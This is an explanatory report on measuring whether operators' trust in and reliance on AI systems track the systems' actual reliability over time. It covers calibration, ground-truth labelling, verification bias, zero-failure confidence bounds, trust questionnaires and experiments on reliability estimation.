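# Measuring whether operators' trust in AI matches its reliability over time

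## What it means for trust to track reliability

People who work with automated systems, such as pilots monitoring an autopilot or radiologists reading scans that software has already marked, have to decide many times a day how much to rely on the machine. Researchers first studied trust in automation in work and industrial settings, and later turned to AI. They ask whether people trust the machine about as much as its performance deserves.

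Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). The review opens with cases of too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some workers rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. These mismatches came to light through accidents and waste, and measurement is a way to find them earlier, while the system is in use.

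### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability, trust and reliance are not clearly separated in everyday speech. *Reliability* is how often the system is right, for a stated task, kind of case, version and period. An *operator* is anyone who uses, supervises or approves the system's output at work. *Trust* is the operator's belief that the system will perform well in a situation where its failure would matter. *Reliance* is the operator's act of following the output, approving it or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See class trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. A rating scale can hardly separate the attitude from the belief, so this report uses "trust" for both. The important distinction for measurement is between what operators think and what they do.

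Researchers use inconsistent terms for trust-related behaviour. A 2021 review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reserves "reliance" for not interfering with a machine and "compliance" for actively accepting its advice or alerts. Other researchers use "dependence". In its broad sense, "reliance" covers all of these.

The reliability of an AI system, an operator's trust in it, and the operator's reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a radiologist works with software that marks scans as clear or suspicious. In March, an update makes the software less reliable, and it misses more small tumours. The radiologist has not yet learned of any missed tumour, so trusts and uses the software as before. In May, a colleague describes an embarrassing miss at another hospital. The radiologist now trusts the software less but has a full list to get through and accepts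 as many of its marks as ever. In July, two colleagues go on leave, the list doubles, and the radiologist stops opening the scans marked clear. The radiologist now relies on the software much more, although neither its reliability nor the radiologist's trust in it has changed.

According to Lee and See, operators' reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it for several reasons. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, and an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. Task difficulty can also make trust and reliance diverge. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people rely more on the machine when they find a task hard, but the machine's errors also become more frequent and more visible on harder tasks, which lowers trust and discourages reliance.

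Laboratory evidence supports separating trust from reliance, though not cleanly. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge 300 times whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares. After each judgment, participants saw an automated aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings, collected every ten trials, showed no significant change in either group. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. These two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself. The analysis covers 80 of 139 recruits because the researchers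 excluded everyone whose unaided accuracy fell below 56.7%.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider literature and found that the correlation across people between trust in a system and dependence on it was quite low. In the experiments that manipulated reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance, but in the colour task only reliance changed. Which of the two responds more may depend on the task, so neither can safely be used as a measure of the other.

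People's use of AI and their trust in it also diverge outside the laboratory. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025). Part of the fall in trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), discussing a similar drop among students, notes that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer. Interviews suggest one reason people use AI they do not much trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited teaching assistants and instructors with more expertise than AI but relied more on AI, which was socially easier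 to approach.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how trust matches a system's capabilities. One of them, *calibration*, is the degree to which the two correspond. On their plot of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The term also applies to how closely operators' reliance on a system matches its capabilities.

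*Resolution* is how strongly trust changes when reliability changes. An operator might work with three versions of a system that are right 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, but expect them to be right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time. The average expectation is exactly correct, but trust varies by only 4 percentage points while reliability varies by 40, so the operator badly overtrusts the worst version and undertrusts the best. Trust can even fall as reliability rises. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), which used an earlier version of the colour task, trust declined while the aid improved from 50% to 100%, but rose when the aid started at 70%. Lee and See cite several studies in which trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some participants and relatively little for others, a difference that a group average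 conceals.

*Specificity* is whether trust varies with reliability across a system's functions and from moment to moment. If an X-ray tool is right on 99% of possible fractures and 85% of possible lung nodules, and the two are equally common, an operator who expects 92% accuracy on both is right about the average but underestimates the tool on fractures and overestimates it on nodules. Specificity in time means that trust follows short-lived changes, such as a camera-based system performing worse in fog, rather than settling at a long-run average. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulator whose automation sometimes swerved into the next lane. Trust dropped immediately and took time to recover. The drivers monitored the automation more when the fault began and less when it ended, so their behaviour was more specific in time than their trust.

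All three properties depend on *ground truth*, the correct answer for a case, established independently of the system and the operator. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply calibration to many decisions that have no such answer. They add that an AI system may change its users' goals, and therefore the standard for judging it, and that the options in real decisions are often not settled. In their example, a hiker in fog follows a correct recommendation for the shorter path, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and suffers a head injury. The correctness of the recommendation is very little help in judging whether the hiker made a good decision.

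The objection limits where calibration applies. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems. A yes-or-no finding that a biopsy or an audit can later confirm is a well-defined problem. Open-ended health advice from a chatbot mostly falls outside that category, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes appropriate reliance in that setting as difficult to define and score.

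### Misuse and disuse

Poor calibration matters because it can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance *misuse*, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. They call neglect or underuse *disuse*. They also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left to supervise it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

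False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose one case in 1,000 has the condition, and a detector catches 99% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the rest. In 100,000 cases, it gives 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. The detector is right in 98% of cases, but about 95% of its alarms are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is responding to the experience that most are false, but will sooner or later ignore a true one.

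Misuse and disuse describe patterns of behaviour, so counting individual cases requires narrower terms. In this narrower sense, *over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use nearly the same definitions and warn against taking agreement as a sign of good judgement, because someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well without distinguishing good advice from bad. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants and so missing failures. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), trace it to manual tasks competing for the operator's attention.

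### Why one measurement is not enough

A single measurement can show trust close to reliability even when the person's trust is not responding to changes in the system. *CRiDiT* (2026), which presents a testbed for tracking trust during use, follows one non-expert through a session on a legal task. The participant's trust score began at 0.658, while the system's score was 0.925. The system's responses then got worse and its score fell to 0.730, but the participant's trust stayed the same. The gap shrank from 0.267 to 0.072, so a measurement at that moment would have shown good calibration even though the participant had not responded to the decline. One step later, trust rose to 0.876 with no change in the system, and the participant was overtrusting it. This is one person in one session, but any single measurement could mislead in the same way.

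Operators can also learn from experience how reliable an AI is, but they do not always do so. Over 50 trials in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants' sense of an AI's accuracy came to follow its real accuracy in three of four conditions, including those where the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low. The researchers inferred that sense from a model of participants' behaviour, and some participants did not learn. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found no such improvement among 418 people who each assessed an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. The smaller number of trials may explain part of the difference. Probably more important, participants were not told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. An operator who never hears how a case turned out is in much the same position. Even good feedback can fail to correct trust.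 *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that leaves a person's stated belief unchanged, feedback that shifts it too little, and feedback that shifts the belief but not reliance. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated measurements of both stated belief and reliance.

Developers keep changing the system. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so the cook has to relearn it every time. After an update, reliability figures from the old version may be out of date, and so may the trust operators built while using it.

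Repeating a survey helps measure changes in trust only if the questions and answer options stay the same. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, which the company presented as a huge increase on the year before. But the answer options had changed. The 87% includes the 48% who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and the 16% who trust it for low-risk tasks only. Those figures don't show whether developers' trust rose, or by how much.

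The scarcity of errors also makes trust hard to measure. An operator who handles 50 cases a day with a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will see about one error every four working weeks. On most days, a careful operator who makes no mistakes will produce the same records as one who approves everything unread. An observer therefore usually cannot tell them apart in a day, and after a month would have only about one case to judge by.

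### An example in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a system gives operators 2,000 yes-or-no recommendations a month, and they accept or override each one. In both month 1 and month 6, 1,900 of the recommendations (95%) are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
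| Month 1 | 1,805 | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| Month 6 | 1,881 | 19 | 80 | 20 |

The system is as reliable in month 6 as in month 1, but the operators treat it differently. *Drift* is a gradual change in trust or reliance that isn't explained by a change in reliability. The table covers only reliance, so finding out what the operators believed in either month would require a separate record.

To find out whether operators still rely on the system as they should, an evaluator has to establish its reliability first, because without ground truth nobody can tell which recommendations were right. The evaluator then records trust and reliance separately and compares both with reliability. One comparison describes only one month, so the evaluator repeats it with the same operators and the same questions, and measures reliability again after every update. Real errors may be too few to show who is still checking,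 so the evaluator also plants *seeded errors*, which are known errors placed among real or realistic cases, and records whether operators catch them. The results can inform a decision at a *deployment gate*, a test with a preset threshold that a system has to pass before an organisation releases it, extends it or keeps it in use.

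## Establishing how reliable the system actually is

An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the total number of outputs, and an evaluator has to define both before counting. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For a tool that marks fractures on X-rays, the evaluator would have to decide whether a mark on the wrong bone counts as an error, and which patients, scanners and software version the error rate covers. Pan and colleagues also decline to calculate rates from incident reports, because these rarely include how much people used the system, so ten known failures could come from 500 cases or 500,000.

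The total number of outputs is usually in the system's logs. Counting the wrong ones is harder, because someone has to know the right answers.

### Where the right answers come from

Later events sometimes show whether a prediction was right. A biopsy confirms or rules out a cancer, and a borrower repays a loan or defaults. But the organisation may have replaced the version that made the prediction by the time it learns the outcome, and in some cases it never learns it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Medicine has similar gaps. Of the 13 studies in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven used a cancer registry to follow up women with clear screens, where a missed cancer would eventually appear.

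The system's output can also change the outcome used to check it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes this problem in clinics. If software correctly warns of sepsis and doctors give antibiotics in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Expert review lets the evaluator measure reliability without waiting for the outcomes of cases. The evaluator draws a random sample of cases and has experts answer each one without seeing what the system recommended or what the operator decided. An expert who sees the system's answer may lean towards it, which would make the system look better than it is.

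Where possible, the experts should also have better information than the system had. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the AI was graded against a person's reading of the same image. But in cadaver research cited in the review, people reading a single film X-ray found only 16% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, compared with 89% for a three-dimensional scan. Software that matched the film readers exactly would score 100% against their readings while missing about five in six lesions.

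Expert reviewers also make mistakes, and these can outnumber the system's errors when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer misjudges 2% of cases. The reviewer flags 98 of the 100 real errors, but also 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The apparent error rate is almost 3% instead of 1%, and two-thirds of the flagged cases are the reviewer's mistakes. A second expert who re-examines every flagged case can remove most of these false flags, but can't recover the two errors the first reviewer missed.

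Having several reviewers vote may not remove bias from the labels. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the rarity of positive cases biases individual judgements, and the bias carries over into the combined labels. Asking reviewers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers improved the combined labels when positive cases were rare.

Prepared answer keys also need checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found faults such as wrong answers in the other 24.

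Extracting answers from existing documents takes less work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the output of an imaging AI. Clinical staff then inspect the disagreements. The language model can extract the wrong diagnosis, and if the radiologist saw the imaging AI's output before writing the report, the report is not independent evidence.

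Many organisations have none of this and instead count events that errors tend to cause. In software, they often count *reverts*, where developers undo a change they had accepted. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the revert rate was 1.1% for changes made by Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.6% for changes made by people. But developers revert only changes whose faults they notice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The share of proposed changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the revert rate stayed flat. This could mean that quality held up, or that fewer people were looking for faults.

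Rejections and later edits are also unreliable signs of error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of AI agents' rejected changes reflected clear failures by the agent. It also cites an analysis in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code. However, a study described in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that human changes more often survived intact. Such studies follow the code for three days to five months or more. They also count edits unrelated to errors, since developers most often modify AI-generated files to add features.

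### The bias from checking only overrides

An organisation with little time for checking may look only at the cases that operators overrode, because it expects to find errors there. The hypothetical system in the previous section was wrong in 100 of 2,000 cases in both month 1 and month 6, but operators accepted more of its wrong recommendations in month 6. Checking only the overrides would therefore find fewer errors in month 6 than in month 1.

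| | Overrides checked | Errors found | Error rate if all accepted cases count as right | Error rate among overrides | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 155 | 60 | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| Month 6 | 39 | 20 | 1% | 51% | 5% |

The operators were catching fewer errors, but an evaluator who treats every accepted case as right would conclude that the error rate had fallen from 3% to 1%. Their growing over-reliance makes the system look more reliable, which would seem to justify relying on it even more. An evaluator who calculates the rate from the overrides alone gets figures that are far too high and move in the opposite direction.

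A random sample of the accepted cases corrects both figures. In month 6, operators accepted 1,961 recommendations, 80 of them wrong. A sample of 200 would contain about eight errors, which scales up to about 78 across all accepted cases. Adding the 20 errors among the overrides gives 98 in 2,000, or 4.9%. The estimate will vary a little by chance, but it no longer depends on how alert the operators were.

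The experts should judge accepted and overridden cases by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test to confirm positive results than to confirm negative ones makes a diagnostic method look more accurate than it is.

Medical researchers call the error from selective checking *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those 40 people are typical of everyone with a normal scan, about 50 people with normal scans and 67 with abnormal scans have cancer, so the scan catches only 57%. This corrected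 estimate depends heavily on the five missed cancers. It would be 69% if the biopsies had found three and 49% if they had found seven.

The correction also assumes that people with normal scans who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. Doctors seldom choose patients for tests at random, so a model's accuracy on tested patients can differ greatly from its accuracy on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination. They measured how often a model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it, where 50% is guessing. The models scored 74% to 77% among examined patients but only 38% to 48% among unexamined patients.

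Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to examine. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive examination only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. Many of these patients are ill, so among examined patients a normal-looking ECG can appear to be a sign of disease. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the unexamined patients had no examination results and the researchers used heart events within 30 days as the outcome instead. But models trained on types of heart attack visible on an ECG still scored 68% to 71%, so the change of outcome is probably not the main reason for the reversal.

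A random sample can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests using limited expert time to review the cases where a model is least certain, which can reveal deterioration sooner. Hard cases are overrepresented in such a sample, so its error rate can't be taken as the system's. To correct for this, the evaluator has to give every case some chance of selection and give less weight to the cases that were more likely to be selected.

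### Kinds of case, versions and repeated tries

Even an unbiased average error rate applies only to one mix of cases. Suppose a system is wrong on 1% of routine cases and 10% of unusual ones. If one case in ten is unusual, the system's overall error rate is 1.9%. If three in ten are unusual, the rate rises to 3.7%, although the system has not changed.

A score based on one answer per case also doesn't show whether the system would get the case right again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each task six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right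 if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times. For the same five models, that figure averaged 86%.

A model that gets a task right on five of its six tries scores 83% for single tries but 33% for four correct answers, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from tasks that a model failed every time and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. An operator can learn that a system always miscounts overlapping objects and count them by hand, but failures that come and go on the same input are much harder to anticipate.

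Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how often these models succeed in ordinary work, but it does show how much a single-try score can conceal. Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistency in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They ran 15 models five times on each task and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, but one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency remained low even as accuracy improved. The newest models in that study date from mid-2026, so later ones may do better.

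Results also differ by kind of task and by version. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the 16-answer score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but 69.9% on visual ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 49.7% overall in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Settings can matter as much as the version number. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its mathematical score fell to 55.1%. An evaluator should therefore record the settings, instructions and connected tools along with the version. The name alone may not identify the model. For example, before the final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

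### How much an error-free run proves

Separate figures for each kind of case and version mean smaller samples, and a small sample from a good system may contain no errors at all. That does not make the error rate zero. Suppose the system has the same probability *p* of being wrong on every case, and that the cases are independent. The chance that one case is right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* cases in a row are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

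(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided they have more than 30 cases. After 1,000 error-free cases, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To show that a system is wrong no more than once in 10,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 30,000 cases without an error, which would take one operator handling 50 cases a day 600 working days. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 47,000 cases.

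The rule applies only to cases that someone has checked against ground truth. A thousand cases without a complaint don't support a bound of 0.3%, because some errors may have gone unnoticed. The bound for a whole sample also doesn't apply to each kind of case in it. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were unusual, the error rate on unusual cases could still be as high as 14%.

In the early 1990s, the same reasoning led software engineers to doubt that testing could ever establish very high reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also assumed a constant probability of failure for each input. They considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, it would take more than a million years on average to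 see a single failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing takes less time for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to about 16 months. Many AI tools fit this description, since a model can work through 30,000 stored cases far faster than operators would encounter them. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. For AI tools, that is often the slow and expensive part.

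*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for predicting future reliability from a failure-free run. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of another *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ hours without one, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). If we count cases instead of hours, an observer who has seen 1,000 error-free cases has about an even chance of seeing at least one error in the next 1,000. For a 95% chance that the next 1,000 will be error-free, the observer would need to have seen 19,000 error-free cases.

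Other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, can justify more confidence before testing begins, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this helps less than one might hope. An observer can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours only if they already believed almost as much before the test.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* nevertheless recommends stating prior information openly, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism accumulates when people combine several bounds. Suppose three parts of a system each pass 1,000 independent tests without an error. Adding their 0.3% bounds gives a total of 0.9%. But if the three error rates added up to 0.9%, the chance of passing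 all 3,000 tests would be only about 0.01%. The 95% bound on the total is 0.3%.

### Updates, new cases and repeated cases

The error rate can't be assumed to stay constant after an update. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, possibly worse, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. The count of cases checked therefore has to restart with each new version. An organisation that handles 2,000 cases a month and updates its system monthly cannot show an error rate below 0.15% from one version's record, even if it checks every case and finds no errors. Showing a rate of one error in 10,000 would take 15 months without an update.

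A history of good updates adds only a little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its goal in all *n* uses so far. For an observer who began with no information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the same formula is applied to updates, ten good ones in a row leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fall short.

A quicker check is to run the new version on stored cases with known answers. These cases become less useful if developers can tune the system to them, which is one reason to keep them private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 tasks and withheld the rest.

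Stored cases also represent past work, and the work may change. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use tests from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. If only the proportions of familiar kinds of case have changed, the evaluator can recalculate the average from the error rate for each kind, as in the step from 1.9% to 3.7% above. But if a hospital buys a new type of scanner, the evaluator has no earlier error rate for its images and needs a new sample.

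The calculations also require independent cases. Running 100 cases ten times each does not provide 1,000 independent cases, because a system that fails a case once may fail it every time. Errors in use can cluster too, for example when a fault affects a whole day's work. Pan and colleagues examined how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly when the researchers assumed independence, but after they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

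## Recording what operators believe and what they do

Once an evaluator knows how often a system is right, they need to find out how often its operators think it is right and what they do with its output. Only the operators can report what they believe. Logs, video and observers' notes can record what they do, but the evaluator has to interpret those records.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation is a checklist of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the five statements about distrust, so that a 7 counts as a 1, and then average all 12 ratings, as *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision*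 does.

That average treats distrust as the opposite of trust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found, as earlier analyses had, that the answers form two related groups instead of one. Suppose one operator, who relies on the system but is wary of it, gives every trust statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 5. Another, who has no strong feelings either way, gives them 4 and 2. Their averages are nearly the same, at 4.75 and 4.83. Reporting trust and distrust separately preserves the difference between the two operators.

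The same paper tested whether trust scores on the checklist change with a system's quality. In its first study, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. People who read about a system that performed well reported much more trust, and the trust scores strongly predicted whether people intended to use the system. Because nobody used one, the study supports the checklist as a measure of opinion but does not show whether it predicts what people do at work.

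The checklist may also miss differences between systems that are both fairly good. In the weather-hazard experiment, average trust was 4.02 among people using the baseline version of the tool, 4.57 with a moderately accurate version and 4.58 with a highly accurate one. Another 27 participants never clicked the link to the final questionnaire. At work, the operators who skip a questionnaire may be the busiest, whose reliance is of most interest.

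Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that, until recently, defence researchers could learn about trust only by watching how much people relied on a system. TOAST has nine statements, four about how well the person understands the system and five about how well it performs. An operator who scores high on performance and low on understanding may judge the system's average performance correctly but have little idea when it fails.

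A questionnaire of twelve or even nine statements is too long to give often. An operator who handles 50 cases a day and responds after every tenth would give 60 answers a day on the 12-item Jian checklist, but five with a single question. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that a 12-item scale interrupts people and may influence how they work with the AI, and offers a tested three-item version. Many researchers instead write a single question of their own, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Changing parts of an established questionnaire can also easily undermine its validity, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025). An evaluator who plans to follow operators for months should therefore start with a short form that researchers have already tested.

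### Asking for a number

An evaluator can't compare a trust score directly with a reliability figure, because the points on a seven-point scale don't correspond to particular levels of reliability. A rating of 5 is 71% of the maximum score, but it lies only 67% of the way from 1 to 7. If the system is right 69% of the time, the first conversion implies that the operator overtrusts it and the second implies that the operator undertrusts it, and neither conversion is justified. An evaluator can therefore use ratings to tell whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it is too high.

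The evaluator can avoid the problem by asking, "Of the next 100 outputs, how many will be right?" An operator who answers 92 when the system is right 95% of the time is undertrusting it by three percentage points. The comparison works only if the question and the reliability figure refer to the same kind of case, the same version of the system and the same definition of an error. It often helps to ask about alarms separately, because an operator could correctly answer "98" about all the outputs of the detector in the first section and "5" about its alarms. For very reliable systems, the evaluator should ask about the next 10,000 outputs, because an operator who expects one error in 1,000 can't express that as a whole number out of 100.

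The estimate leaves out part of what people mean by trust, such as whether the operator understands how the system works or thinks it is honest. An estimate for ordinary cases also doesn't show what the operator expects in dangerous ones, so the evaluator has to ask about those too.

Asking operators how accurate a system has been is slightly different from asking about its next 100 outputs, because their answer about the future also draws on what they expect to change, for example after an update. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants estimated as a percentage how accurate a system had been in the round they had just finished, without counting its mistakes. Their estimates were lower after the third round than after the first.

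Some studies ask people whether they are confident and report the percentage who say yes. For one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 93.8% of participants reported confidence in correctness, while accuracy was 47.8%. Participants were clearly too confident, but the 46-point gap does not measure by how much, because 93.8% is a share of people rather than an average estimate of the chance of being right. If each confident person had put that chance at 60%, the group's average estimate would have been only about 10 points too high.

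### How well people estimate reliability

In three experiments, 240 participants classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each case they learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one of them from 90% to 30% and back. On average the estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind and never quite reached it. Whether the aid's most recent classification was correct had a large effect on the estimates.

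A simple learning rule produces this pattern. After each case, the person moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.1, a single error lowers an estimate of 95 to 85.5, and about ten right outputs in a row bring it back to 95. The model that fitted the participants best overall combined two such rules, a slow one for ordinary times and a fast one that takes over when outcomes are very different from what the person expected. But participants differed widely, and other models fitted some of them better.

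An operator who answers just after an error may therefore give a much lower estimate than they would have given an hour earlier. The evaluator should ask at fixed times and record how long ago the operator last learned of an error. The form can also make answers hard to interpret. In the ship experiments, the slider started at 50%, and the researchers had to exclude 20 other people, some of whom had left it there more than half the time. An empty box would have made it easier to tell an estimate of 50% from no estimate.

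Estimating reliability accurately and noticing when it changes are separate abilities, which the first section called calibration and resolution. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates both, while varying how much experience people have with a system and how noticeable its errors are. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when people first report that an aid has become worse. Its 60 participants worked with aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Some people will report a decline that has not happened, so the condition with no loss is essential for measuring how many do.

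A five-point drop in an aid's accuracy is hard to notice. Over 100 cases, a drop from 90% to 85% adds about five errors, but chance alone often changes the count by three or more. An operator who doesn't report the drop within 100 cases may still have been paying full attention.

### Trust and use among army aviators

Researchers need to record what operators do as well as what they believe, because operators may not act on their beliefs. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether they do in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, with 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In a simulator, each aviator monitored systems, answered communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at the same time. Automation was available for all four tasks. The aviators could switch it on unprompted (*delegation*)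 or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped (*compliance*). The software also logged how long the automation stayed on.

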